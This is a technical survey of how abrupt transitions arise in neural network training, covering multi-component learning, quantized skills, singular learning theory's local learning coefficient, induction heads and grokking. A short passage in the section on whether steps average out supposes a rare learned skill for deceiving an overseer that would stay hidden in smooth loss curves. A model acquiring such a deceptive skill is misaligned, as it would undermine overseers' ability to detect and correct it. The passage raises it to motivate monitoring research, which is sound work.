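On each plateau, the network is close to a state in which it represents some modes fully and others not at all. The gradient is zero at that state, but Saxe and colleagues' analysis shows that the state is unstable, and therefore a saddle, unless the network already represents the strongest modes it has room for. Training moves from one saddle to the next until it reaches a minimum. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and each move is a dynamical transition in the strict sense.

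A hidden layer with $N$ units can represent at most $N$ modes, and the network learns the $N$ strongest. A wider network would therefore go through the same early steps and then learn weaker modes.

But the later steps overlap. If the modes have strengths 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and all start at 0.001, the tenth reaches its halfway point at about 23.0 and the eleventh at about 24.7, yet each takes 22 time units or more to rise from 10% to 90%. Many modes therefore grow at once, and the loss has no plateau between them. Every mode still follows an S-curve, but only the first few could be visible in the total loss.

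The exact solution assumes that modes do not compete for the same hidden units, but they do compete when training starts from random weights. Saxe and colleagues simulated that case with 32 inputs whose features followed a tree of categories. The formula still fitted the curves reasonably well. A network with nonlinear units behaved similarly, though the researchers warned that this match was "likely to be problem dependent". According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field's theory, deep linear networks are also good models of some kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without human labels. It is much less clear whether a language model's abilities correspond to such modes.

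### Parts that work only together

In 2022, AI alignment researchers proposed a more general explanation, which they called multi-component learning. Two of an attention head's four matrices determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and the other two determine what information it carries forward. The head is useful only if all four are roughly right. While three are still random, improving the fourth hardly changes the loss, so its gradient is tiny. As each matrix improves, the gradients for the others grow, and learning accelerates.

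A task that depends on a single number has no plateau, for the same reason that a network in the kernel regime has none. With two or more parts there is a plateau, and it gets longer as the number of parts increases. Suppose a mechanism's output is the product of $m$ equal parts, each of size $w$ with a final value of 1. Early in training, each part grows as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx w^{m-1}$$

If the parts start at a tenth of their final size, this rule brings them to full size after about 2.3 time units for two parts, 9 for three and 50 for four. (The real times are somewhat longer because growth slows near the target.)

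The researchers also ran simulations in which pairs of vectors had to reproduce a target matrix. When the target needed only one pair, the loss fell a little at first as the useless random part of the weights decayed. It then plateaued until the useful part had grown, after which it dropped again. With 100-dimensional vectors and a target that needed 100 pairs, the plateau vanished and the loss followed something like a power law, because there were so many random vectors that some part of every target had a useful gradient from the beginning.

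In a few further runs, the plateau returned when Adam, a widely used adaptive optimiser, replaced plain gradient descent. So adding more components does not reliably smooth the curve, even in a toy problem.

None of this requires a phase transition in the physicist's sense, and Murfet thinks the S-shaped loss curve belongs more to dynamical systems theory.

The explanation predicts that larger networks will still show S-curves wherever a mechanism needs several parts at once, because the argument doesn't depend directly on network size. A wider network may get through the plateau sooner, since it starts with more random candidates for each part. But the explanation doesn't specify how much of the total loss depends on one mechanism, which determines whether anyone would notice its S-curve.

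### Common skills before rare ones

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, do put a number on that. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that the frequency with which the quanta are needed follows a power law. If each token needs at most one quantum, the $k$-th most common is needed on a share

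$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all tokens, where $\alpha$ is positive and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the tokens that need it. After the $n$ most common skills, the loss that the network could still remove is

$$R_n=(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx\frac{b-a}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk=\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

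So the remaining loss falls as a power law in the number of skills. The next skill removes about $(b-a)\,n^{-(\alpha+1)}/\zeta(\alpha+1)$. Dividing this by $R_n$ gives its share of the remaining loss:

$$\frac{\text{loss removed by the next skill}}{R_n}\approx\frac{\alpha}{n}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the next skill accounts for about 5% of the remaining loss when the network has 10 skills and 0.005% when it has 10,000. The network can still learn each new skill abruptly, and the loss on the tokens that need it still drops from $b$ to $a$. In this model, transitions persist in larger networks but become too small to see in the total loss.

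If every skill in the model takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, $n$, is proportional to the parameter count $N$, and the remaining loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a network instead needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, the $n$-th skill requires an amount of data proportional to $1/p_n$. The number of skills then grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ with the amount of data $D$, and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. For $\alpha=0.5$, ten times the parameters allow ten times as many skills, while ten times the data allow only about 4.6 times as many.

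Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with one hidden layer on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. Each input held 100 random bits and a label for one subtask, and the network had to predict whether the number of ones among three bits specific to that subtask was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with $\alpha=0.4$.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the total loss fell smoothly. The same pattern appeared across networks of different widths and training sets of different sizes. Networks learned each subtask only above a certain scale, and that scale was roughly smaller for more frequent subtasks. The results across widths were noisier, perhaps because the random initial weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

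The experiment shows that smooth curves can hide many abrupt changes, but its task was designed to have separate skills, so it doesn't establish that language models work this way.

### Evidence from language models

For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. They measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. The mean loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller models. They excluded the largest model from this estimate because it did not fit the trend. If 0.083 is $\alpha$, the next skill learned after the first 10,000 accounts for only 0.0008% of the remaining loss, one sixth of the share in the example above.

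Tokens differed widely in how their loss changed with model size. For some, it dropped sharply at one size, as the theory predicts when a token depends on a single skill. More often, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call these two patterns "monogenic" and "polygenic", terms borrowed from genetics, where a trait may depend on one gene or many. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, or quanta. But they had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

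They then tried to find the skills by grouping tokens with similar gradients, assuming that two predictions using the same internal mechanism would push the weights in similar directions. They applied this to 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model continued sequences of numbers.

If group sizes reflect how often the model uses each skill, they should fall with rank as a power law with slope −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues consider compatible because their method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But that uncertainty is more than twice $\alpha$, so only a slope far from −1.08 would have counted against the prediction. The slope is therefore weaker evidence that skills follow the predicted distribution than the coherent groups are that models have recognisable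 skills.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. A smooth underlying process might explain the gradual curves more simply than many quanta per token.

The power law in the loss does not settle the matter either, because other assumptions also lead to it. The model of Bordelon and colleagues produces a power law without discrete skills. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) includes jumps, but instead of power-law frequencies it assumes that barriers separate the successive solutions a network finds and that their heights follow an exponential distribution. If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law.

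*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines the quanta explanation with an older one, in which a network gradually approximates a function over data that vary in relatively few directions. A smooth curve with the right exponent could come from separate steps, continuous improvement or a mixture of both.

### How far the steps overlap

The quantization model treats each skill as either present or absent, which leaves out how long the skill takes to learn. Nam (2024), in *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, accounts for learning time with a model that can be solved analytically. It combines the multiplied layers of a deep linear network with skills that appear at power-law frequencies. Each skill is a ready-made feature, so the model only has to learn how strongly to use it.

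With two weights per skill and squared error, a skill that appears on a share $p_k$ of examples grows as

$$\frac{du_k}{dt}=2p_k\,u_k(1-u_k)$$

This is the same equation that governs Saxe and colleagues' modes, with a skill's frequency determining how fast it is learned. A skill half as common takes twice as long to learn, so the time for the $k$-th skill grows as $k^{\alpha+1}$. Michaud and colleagues had suggested this relation for training steps only as a plausible mechanism, but here it follows from gradient descent.

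The equation also shows that a skill's rise takes up a fixed fraction of its arrival time. If every skill starts at 0.001, each goes from 10% to 90% learned between about 0.68 and 1.32 times the time it takes to be half learned. For $\alpha=0.5$, about 4,600 skills are between 10% and 90% when the 10,000th is half learned. This overlap makes the total loss even smoother than the $\alpha/n$ formula implies.

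Nam derives how the loss scales with training time, data, parameters and compute in the parity task, and extends the model to predict when individual skills emerge in a two-layer network. The network matched the model fairly well, even though it had to learn its own features and nothing forced its skills to stay separate. Nam attributes this to the network learning skills in stages, which reduces interference between them. This is encouraging for the quantization model, but the parity task makes separation easy, since each subtask has its own label and the skills are uncorrelated.

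### The case that steps average out

In a forum debate about singular learning theory, one critic doubted that individual transitions would matter much in large models. The critic expected the learning of safety-relevant behaviours to be spread across a large fraction of the parameters. Such learning might not involve anything like a phase transition, or it might involve a huge number of tiny ones of varying size that average out into something messier. The critic accepted that many or most interesting mechanisms have several parts, but doubted that this gave researchers a useful way to study them.

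Another participant thought most transitions happen over relatively few training steps. The critic answered that all known transitions seem to take up a fairly large part of a run on a logarithmic axis, perhaps more than 5%. Models like Nam's support the critic, because in a run of 100,000 steps, a rise that lasts from 0.68 to 1.32 times the arrival time takes up about 6% of a logarithmic axis.

Murfet had answered a similar worry earlier, when a commenter on the Timaeus announcement suggested that transitions would be happening all the time. He described transitions as ranging from big to small, with the most significant, such as the onset of in-context learning, being the easiest to find. For small transitions, he pointed to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Toy models go through a transition when features enter superposition, and he expected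 the same in larger models. He did not expect researchers to be overwhelmed by small transitions, because they are hard to see.

This is a good answer to the worry about being overwhelmed, but less reassuring about safety. In the quantization model, how much a skill lowers the loss depends on how often it is useful in the training text and how much it helps there. A skill for deceiving an overseer could be very rare in that text and still matter enormously. Murfet's ordering would help most if the changes that reorganise the network were also the dangerous ones, but neither theory gives a reason to expect that.

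The critic's two alternatives would also look different in tests. If there are many tiny transitions, a researcher who tests the right examples can recover each step, which averaging over all the other tokens had hidden. If learning is truly diffuse, progress would look gradual on any set of examples. Some experiments on small models do find steps under a smooth total loss. The many tokens that improve at several model sizes fit either alternative, since several small steps on the same token also look gradual.

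### What could keep the steps large

The $\alpha/n$ formula depends on skills being independent. If many skills share a prerequisite, they can all become learnable at once. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 10,000 skills already learned, one more removes 0.005% of the remaining loss. But if a missing mechanism holds back the next 1,000 skills and they all arrive together when it forms, the remaining loss falls by

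$$1-\left(\frac{11{,}000}{10{,}000}\right)^{-0.5}\approx 4.7\%$$

That is about as much as a single skill removed when the network had only ten. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that quanta may depend on one another in a hierarchy, which their model leaves out. In-context learning looks like a transition of this kind, because many predictions benefit from earlier text once the network can use it. Later transitions would be this visible only if large networks had further prerequisites that hold back many skills at once, and it is unclear how many remain after early training.

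The frequency distribution of skills matters just as much. If each skill were half as common as the one before, the next skill would always account for half of the remaining loss, and steps would stay visible at any scale. But with a fixed number of parameters per skill, the loss would fall exponentially with model size. The slow power law across most of the Pythia models is evidence against such a distribution, at least for the skills that contribute most to the average loss.

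Skills can also share components without one being a prerequisite for the other. *Developmental stages in multi problem grokking* trained a network on addition and multiplication together and found no separate stages in the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the network's effective complexity. When one type of problem was more common, the coefficient began to fall earlier, consistent with faster grokking of that type, but its curve kept the same overall shape.

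The two skills may share machinery, in which case it would be wrong to count them as independent quanta. Or they may form separately, but a single number for the whole network is too coarse to show it. Measurements restricted to some of the weights or some of the data could help distinguish these possibilities. Murfet offered such measurements in reply to the critic's worry that there are too many transitions to follow.

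## Singular learning theory and its measurements

The measurements Murfet had in mind come from singular learning theory, which gives a formula for when a Bayesian posterior shifts from one region of weights to another. The theory also defines the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number that researchers can estimate at any checkpoint of a real training run. Much of the evidence for training stages that don't show up in a smooth loss curve comes from these estimates.

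### Why neural networks are singular

The simplest statistical models, such as a bell curve with adjustable mean and spread, are regular, meaning that every small change to the parameters changes the predictions. Neural networks are singular, because some changes to their weights do not change the function they compute. The network $f=ab$ gives the same output for $a=b=1$ as for $a=2$, $b=\tfrac12$, or any other pair with $ab=1$. In a larger network, doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving those coming out of it leaves the output unchanged. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

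The LLC, written $\lambda$, measures how much of this freedom there is around a particular setting of the weights, $w^*$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. If the loss is $u^2+v^2$, the low-loss weights form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $f=ab$ with a target of 1, they form a strip along the curve $ab=1$. Its width shrinks as $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ even though the network has two weights.

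In simple cases like these, each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to $\lambda$. A direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing. A regular model with $d$ parameters therefore has $\lambda=d/2$, and redundant parameters lower the value. For this reason, researchers interpret $\lambda$ as the effective complexity of a solution.

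### The free energy of a region

The free energy of a region $W$ of weights is

$$F_n(W)=-\ln\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\;nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $L_n$ the average loss on them, $\varphi$ the prior, $w^*$ the best setting of the weights in the region, and $\lambda$ the LLC at that setting. A region's posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-F_n(W)}$, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

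The first term is the cost of predicting badly. The second term comes from volume. After $n$ samples, only weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the best still contribute much to the integral. Their volume is about $(1/n)^\lambda$, and the negative logarithm of that is $\lambda\ln n$. Watanabe's full formula has further terms that grow more slowly than $\ln n$, including a constant for the region's prior volume. (The two uniform regions in the earlier example differed only in loss and in that constant.)

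Suppose region B has a loss lower than region A's by 0.01 nats per sample and a $\lambda$ higher by 5. Then

$$F_n(B)-F_n(A)\approx-0.01\,n+5\ln n$$

At 1,000 samples the difference is about +25, which makes A more than ten billion times as probable as B. The sign changes at about $n=4{,}200$. Near that point, B's share of the posterior rises from 10% to 90% within roughly 500 samples. At 10,000 samples the difference is about −54, and A's probability is negligible.

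The advantage of a lower loss grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty for complexity grows only as $\ln n$. More data therefore moves the posterior towards regions with lower loss and higher $\lambda$, and a smaller improvement in loss requires more data. If B's loss were lower by only 0.001, the posterior would move to B at about 54,500 samples. So transitions can continue as the data grows, as long as there is another region with lower loss and higher $\lambda$.

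The formula is much less informative about larger models, because $n$ counts samples, not parameters. Adding parameters changes the regions, their losses and their values of $\lambda$. If a mechanism reduced loss and raised $\lambda$ by as much in a larger network as in a smaller one, it would take over at about the same $n$, but the theory gives no general reason to expect either effect to stay the same size. The formula is also an approximation for large $n$ with the model held fixed. Chen and colleagues warn that theory alone may not be able to establish whether the approximation holds at the sample sizes where the dominant region changes.

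### A toy network where theory and sampling agree

Chen and colleagues checked the formula in the toy model of superposition, a network small enough to analyse by hand. The model compresses six features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. It has 18 parameters, and its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one for each feature. At many of its critical points, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The model represents all six features when the polygon is a hexagon, but only five when it is a pentagon.

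The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and $\lambda=7$, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and $\lambda=8.5$. The hexagon's $\lambda$ is 1.5 higher because representing the sixth feature fixes three parameters that were free before, and each adds ½.

With these values, the formula predicts that the hexagon will overtake the pentagon at about 600 samples. Chen and colleagues then drew weights from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each sample size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700 samples. Below about 400 samples, they could not classify the polygons reliably.

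They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss moved from plateau to plateau, and the loss at each plateau matched that of a critical point they had already classified. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC jumped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

But none of Chen and colleagues' gradient descent runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the Bayesian transition with the best support. They suggest that this transition may still occur, with a low probability at each step.

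### How researchers estimate the coefficient

For a real network nobody can calculate $V(\epsilon)$, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. They start at a checkpoint $w^*$ and take many small steps. Each step combines a gradient step on the loss, a pull back towards $w^*$, and some random noise. This method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, produces weights that come approximately from the distribution

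$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss confines the samples, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they stay near the checkpoint. The estimate is the average rise in loss, suitably scaled:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\overline{L_n(w)}-L_n(w^*)\right)$$

where the bar denotes the average over the sampled weights. If many directions are harmless, the samples wander without much increase in loss, and the estimate is low.

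The settings affect the result. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, work out the case of a purely quadratic loss. A direction with curvature $\mu$ then contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

If $n\beta\mu$ is a hundred times $\gamma$, the direction adds 0.495 to the estimate, close to the maximum of one half. If it is a hundredth of $\gamma$, the direction adds 0.005. In effect, the estimate counts steep directions, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine how steep a direction must be to count. A change in the estimate between two checkpoints means little unless both use the same settings.

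The theory defines $\lambda$ at a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The samples can then have a lower loss than the checkpoint, which may make the estimate of $\lambda$ negative. Chen and colleagues got negative values at the most degenerate critical points, but the estimates still ranked the points correctly.

### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the LLC through the training of two transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, was given noisy input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule and trained to predict the output for the next input. Strong localisation towards each checkpoint kept the LLC estimates stable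 throughout training.

They smoothed the LLC curve lightly and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages for the language model:

1. It learned which token tends to follow which.
2. It learned common longer sequences and began to use position in the text.
3. Heads that attend to the previous token formed, the first half of the induction mechanism.
4. The induction heads themselves formed, and in-context learning improved.
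5. Training converged.

The regression model first learned to give the best answer possible without using the examples in its input. It then learned to use the examples, and later specialised to the kinds of task in its training data. As it specialised, the LLC fell and some of the network's parts became simpler.

The main evidence that training has stages is that, in most of them, separate measures of structure and behaviour changed within the same interval. Other seeds also gave similar divisions. The plateaus alone would not be enough, because any curve that rises and falls levels off somewhere. Standard measures of curvature did not show the boundaries clearly in the regression model, which suggests that the LLC measures something they don't. But Hoogland and colleagues knew from earlier work that induction heads would form in such a language model, and they looked for matching changes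 after drawing the boundaries.

The language model's loss had no series of plateaus, and its gradient never approached zero. The model was therefore never near a critical point of the total loss, where the theory defines the LLC. One working hypothesis is that the model is near a critical point for some subset of the data, which fits Murfet's view that training involves many local transitions. For larger models, Hoogland and colleagues expect qualitative changes to be more gradual, with only brief pauses between them.

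In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), George Wang and colleagues measured the local learning coefficient of single components, such as an attention head, to see where in a network a change happens. They let only that component's weights vary and held the rest fixed. According to Ji and colleagues, the coefficients distinguished the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms were already known.

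The coefficients of individual heads do not generally add up to the coefficient of the heads taken together. If two weights affect the loss only through their sum, as in $(u+v)^2$, each has a coefficient of ½ on its own, and the pair also has ½. The joint coefficient can also exceed the sum, as when either of two heads can compensate for the other. Varying one head alone then leaves the loss unchanged, so each has a coefficient of zero, but varying both together raises the loss.

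### Models with billions of parameters

The largest models researchers have studied with these methods appear to have 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) linked the LLC to how far a network can be compressed, in models including Pythia networks of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 2026, another group applied a related method, susceptibilities, to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores other models' answers) to remove biases from it.

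A susceptibility measures how a component responds to a small change in the data. For example, one might slightly increase the share of code in the data and record how the loss associated with one head shifts among the sampled weights. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe susceptibilities as connecting data to structure, whereas the LLC measures only how complex a solution is. That makes susceptibilities more promising for finding small, local transitions.

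None of this work maps the stages of a large model's training. Ji and colleagues point out that estimates at this scale covered either whole models or components whose roles nobody had independently established. Without a known mechanism to compare against, a bend in an LLC curve is hard to interpret.

Their own study identified such a mechanism in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They used interventions to find 26 components involved in closing nested brackets correctly, and measured the local geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at all 154 public checkpoints. The model learned the task gradually and only in part. By the end of training, the correct bracket was its top prediction in about 60% of cases with four bracket types. The study therefore tests whether local geometry tracks a mechanism as it forms, but not whether it can reveal an abrupt transition.

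Ji and colleagues first found that, with the usual settings, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When localisation was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected almost nothing but the pull towards the checkpoint. The researchers solved the problem by accepting only samples that kept the predictions nearly unchanged.

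They then compared changes in each component's average curvature with changes in how much removing it worsened the predictions. The median correlation across components was 0.51, but most of it came from a trend across the whole model. The correlation was still 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the typical removal effect across the model instead of the component's own.

A count of steep directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. But for the 26 components in the bracket mechanism, the count had a correlation of only 0.09 with their growth in importance. These components became more important by having a stronger effect along directions that were already steep, which leaves the count unchanged. A mechanism can therefore grow substantially while a measure of this kind barely changes.

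Within the region where predictions held steady, corrections beyond simple curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate at a typical setting. This weakens one of the main arguments for the LLC, that it captures degeneracy that curvature misses. It does not refute Hoogland and colleagues, who studied whole networks and compared the LLC with cruder summaries of curvature. Ji and colleagues also studied only one model and one artificial task. On natural text with brackets, the agreement between a component's LLC and the effect of removing it fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

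### Does gradient descent go through Bayesian transitions?

Hoogland and colleagues conjectured in their 2023 agenda that most of what people call phase transitions in training are genuine transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. A commenter on the Timaeus announcement challenged this, attributing the S-curves around induction heads to multi-component learning, which needs no competition between regions of a posterior. The commenter also asked researchers to say whether they mean an S-shaped curve or a claim about the underlying mechanism, since the second needs more evidence.

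Murfet agreed that the S-curves in toy models of multi-component learning are dynamical transitions. He then gave a condition for a Bayesian transition to underlie a dynamical one. If training moves from a critical point A to a critical point B with a lower loss, he said, then for large enough $n$ the only real obstacle is the requirement that the LLC be higher at B.

This follows from the free energy formula. If B has the lower loss and the higher $\lambda$, A has the lower free energy at small $n$ and B at large $n$, so their free energies must cross at some $n$. If B has both the lower loss and the lower $\lambda$, its free energy is lower at every $n$, at least in the two leading terms, so there is no crossing. Murfet conceded that the condition would be hard to prove outside toy models, but researchers can estimate the LLC at both points and compare the estimates.

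In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues concluded that all the dynamical transitions they saw probably have Bayesian counterparts, except for two where the analysis was inconclusive. In the small language model, the LLC rose in most stages but fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and the researchers had no explanation. Because loss also fell in that stage, it does not meet Murfet's condition.

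Meeting the condition is also fairly weak evidence of a phase transition, because a network that gradually became more accurate and more complex would meet it at any two checkpoints. The condition does not predict timing either. In the example above, the crossing comes at 4,200 samples regardless of when, or whether, gradient descent moves from A to B.

In her review of the agenda, Vanessa Kosoy identifies two missing pieces that explain much of this difficulty. The first is how SGD relates to ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable. She suggests that researchers might extend the theory to SGD or to another practical algorithm, such as a random sampling procedure that approaches the Bayesian answer if run long enough. Perhaps some geometric quantity determines how long that takes, much as $\lambda$ determines how much data a Bayesian learner needs.

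Kosoy's second missing piece is an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. The theory covers a vast class of models, most of which would be useless for language. A universal property might explain why transformers, or something like them, work about as well as anything could. Kosoy thinks singular learning theory would become the theory of deep learning if both pieces were in place. The second piece also matters for scale, because making predictions about larger transformers requires knowing how their particular regions and coefficients change with size.

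In 2026, the link between singular learning theory and SGD training had still not been established. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to stages in SGD training. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, also leaves open whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

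Researchers can make measurements without settling this. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model. The LLC then describes the landscape around the checkpoint, regardless of how training got there, but it does not show where training will go next.

### Predicting a transition in advance

No one has yet used these methods to predict a transition in a training run before it happened. Barez and colleagues argue that the evidence for early warning, including evidence from the LLC, is retrospective.

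The closest thing to a successful prediction is the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 samples. To make it, Chen and colleagues needed the exact loss and LLC of both shapes, and they predicted a change in the posterior, not in a training run. In a language model, the LLC at a checkpoint describes the region that training has already reached. Nobody knows the loss or LLC of the region that comes next, so the formula can't be used to predict the transition to it.

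A more modest aim is to detect a transition while it is happening. Murfet reported in 2023 that transitions in the toy model seemed to show up in the LLC before they showed up in the loss. To show that this works in larger models, researchers would have to choose the measurement and an alarm threshold before training, then count both false alarms and detected transitions.

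## Experiments on small models: what makes learning abrupt

In small networks, researchers can look for the cause of a transition by intervening in training, because even precise measurement does not reveal the cause. They can block a mechanism, supply a finished part of it or change the data, then train again and see whether the transition moves, smooths out or disappears. They have done this for induction heads, grokking and the learning of grammar.

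### What induction heads need

Olsson and colleagues studied models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, but most of their causal evidence comes from small ones. These had one to six layers and were trained on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. The transition came somewhat earlier in the small models, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens into training.

Changes in individual predictions fit the induction mechanism. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language modelling would not explain why the "Mrs Potter" prediction got worse.

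An induction head normally needs two layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head, in a later layer, then compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position to find a match.

Olsson and colleagues made this easier with a "smeared key", which mixes the key $k_j$ at position $j$ with the key before it:

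$$k_j'=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at each position describes the previous token, so a single layer can form an induction head. With this change, a one-layer model went through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. The researchers tried the change only at these two depths, but the results show that in small models the transition depends on how easily induction heads can form.

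They also removed heads from trained small models, one at a time. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The results were less conclusive for small models that also had feed-forward layers, where in-context learning can come from interactions between the two kinds of layer.

### Why induction heads form abruptly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined the parts of an induction head to find out why it forms so suddenly. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on a small matching task. Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then one of the characters again, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorising them was useless.

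The network first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen. These guesses were right half the time, and the loss stayed near $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Then the loss dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions added up. The strongest got about 98% of inputs right on its own, and the others together did about as well without it. The extra heads made learning faster, but they weren't the reason for the jump. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one working head in the second layer, it still learned abruptly, though later.

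To find the reason, the researchers used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they fixed part of the network's internal activity at the values that a finished mechanism would produce, and let the network learn the rest. A product of three numbers shows the logic. If the output is $abc$ and the target is 1, gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc)$$

While $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, $a$ grows at about a hundredth of the speed it would have if both were 1. Clamping both at 1 reduces the equation to $da/dt=1-a$, which has no plateau. Clamping only $c$ at 1 leaves the two-weight network $f=ab$, which has an S-curve.

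The transformer behaved in much the same way:

- With the first layer's work supplied, the loss still dropped abruptly, over about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000.
- With everything supplied that the network needed to find the matching character, so that it only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly.
- With only the copying supplied, there was a short plateau and then a quick drop.
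- With both the first layer's work and the copying supplied, the loss curve was close to a smooth exponential.

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to develop together: carrying information about each token to the next position, matching the current token against it, and copying the label to the output. Researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy. Each part seems to improve smoothly once the others are in place, so the jump comes from the parts depending on one another. Their experiments directly support multi-component learning, though in one small network on an artificial task.

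Singh and colleagues also used clamping to explain why the transition is sometimes delayed. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the matching part, and adding more possible labels slowed only the copying part, but either change delayed the whole transition. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could make induction heads form later in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

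### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a grokking network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but the network did badly on the remaining pairs until about epoch 10,000.

The finished network does addition by rotating around a circle. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives every candidate answer $c$ a score made of terms of the form

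$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency $k$, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network adds up terms at five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

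This let them define two progress measures, quantities that track the mechanism before behaviour changes. "Restricted loss" is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept. "Excluded loss" is its loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, which rises as the network comes to depend on the circle method instead of memory.

The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 epochs. Test loss then stayed flat until epoch 9,400, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the general method was forming while the network's answers to new problems were still wrong. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

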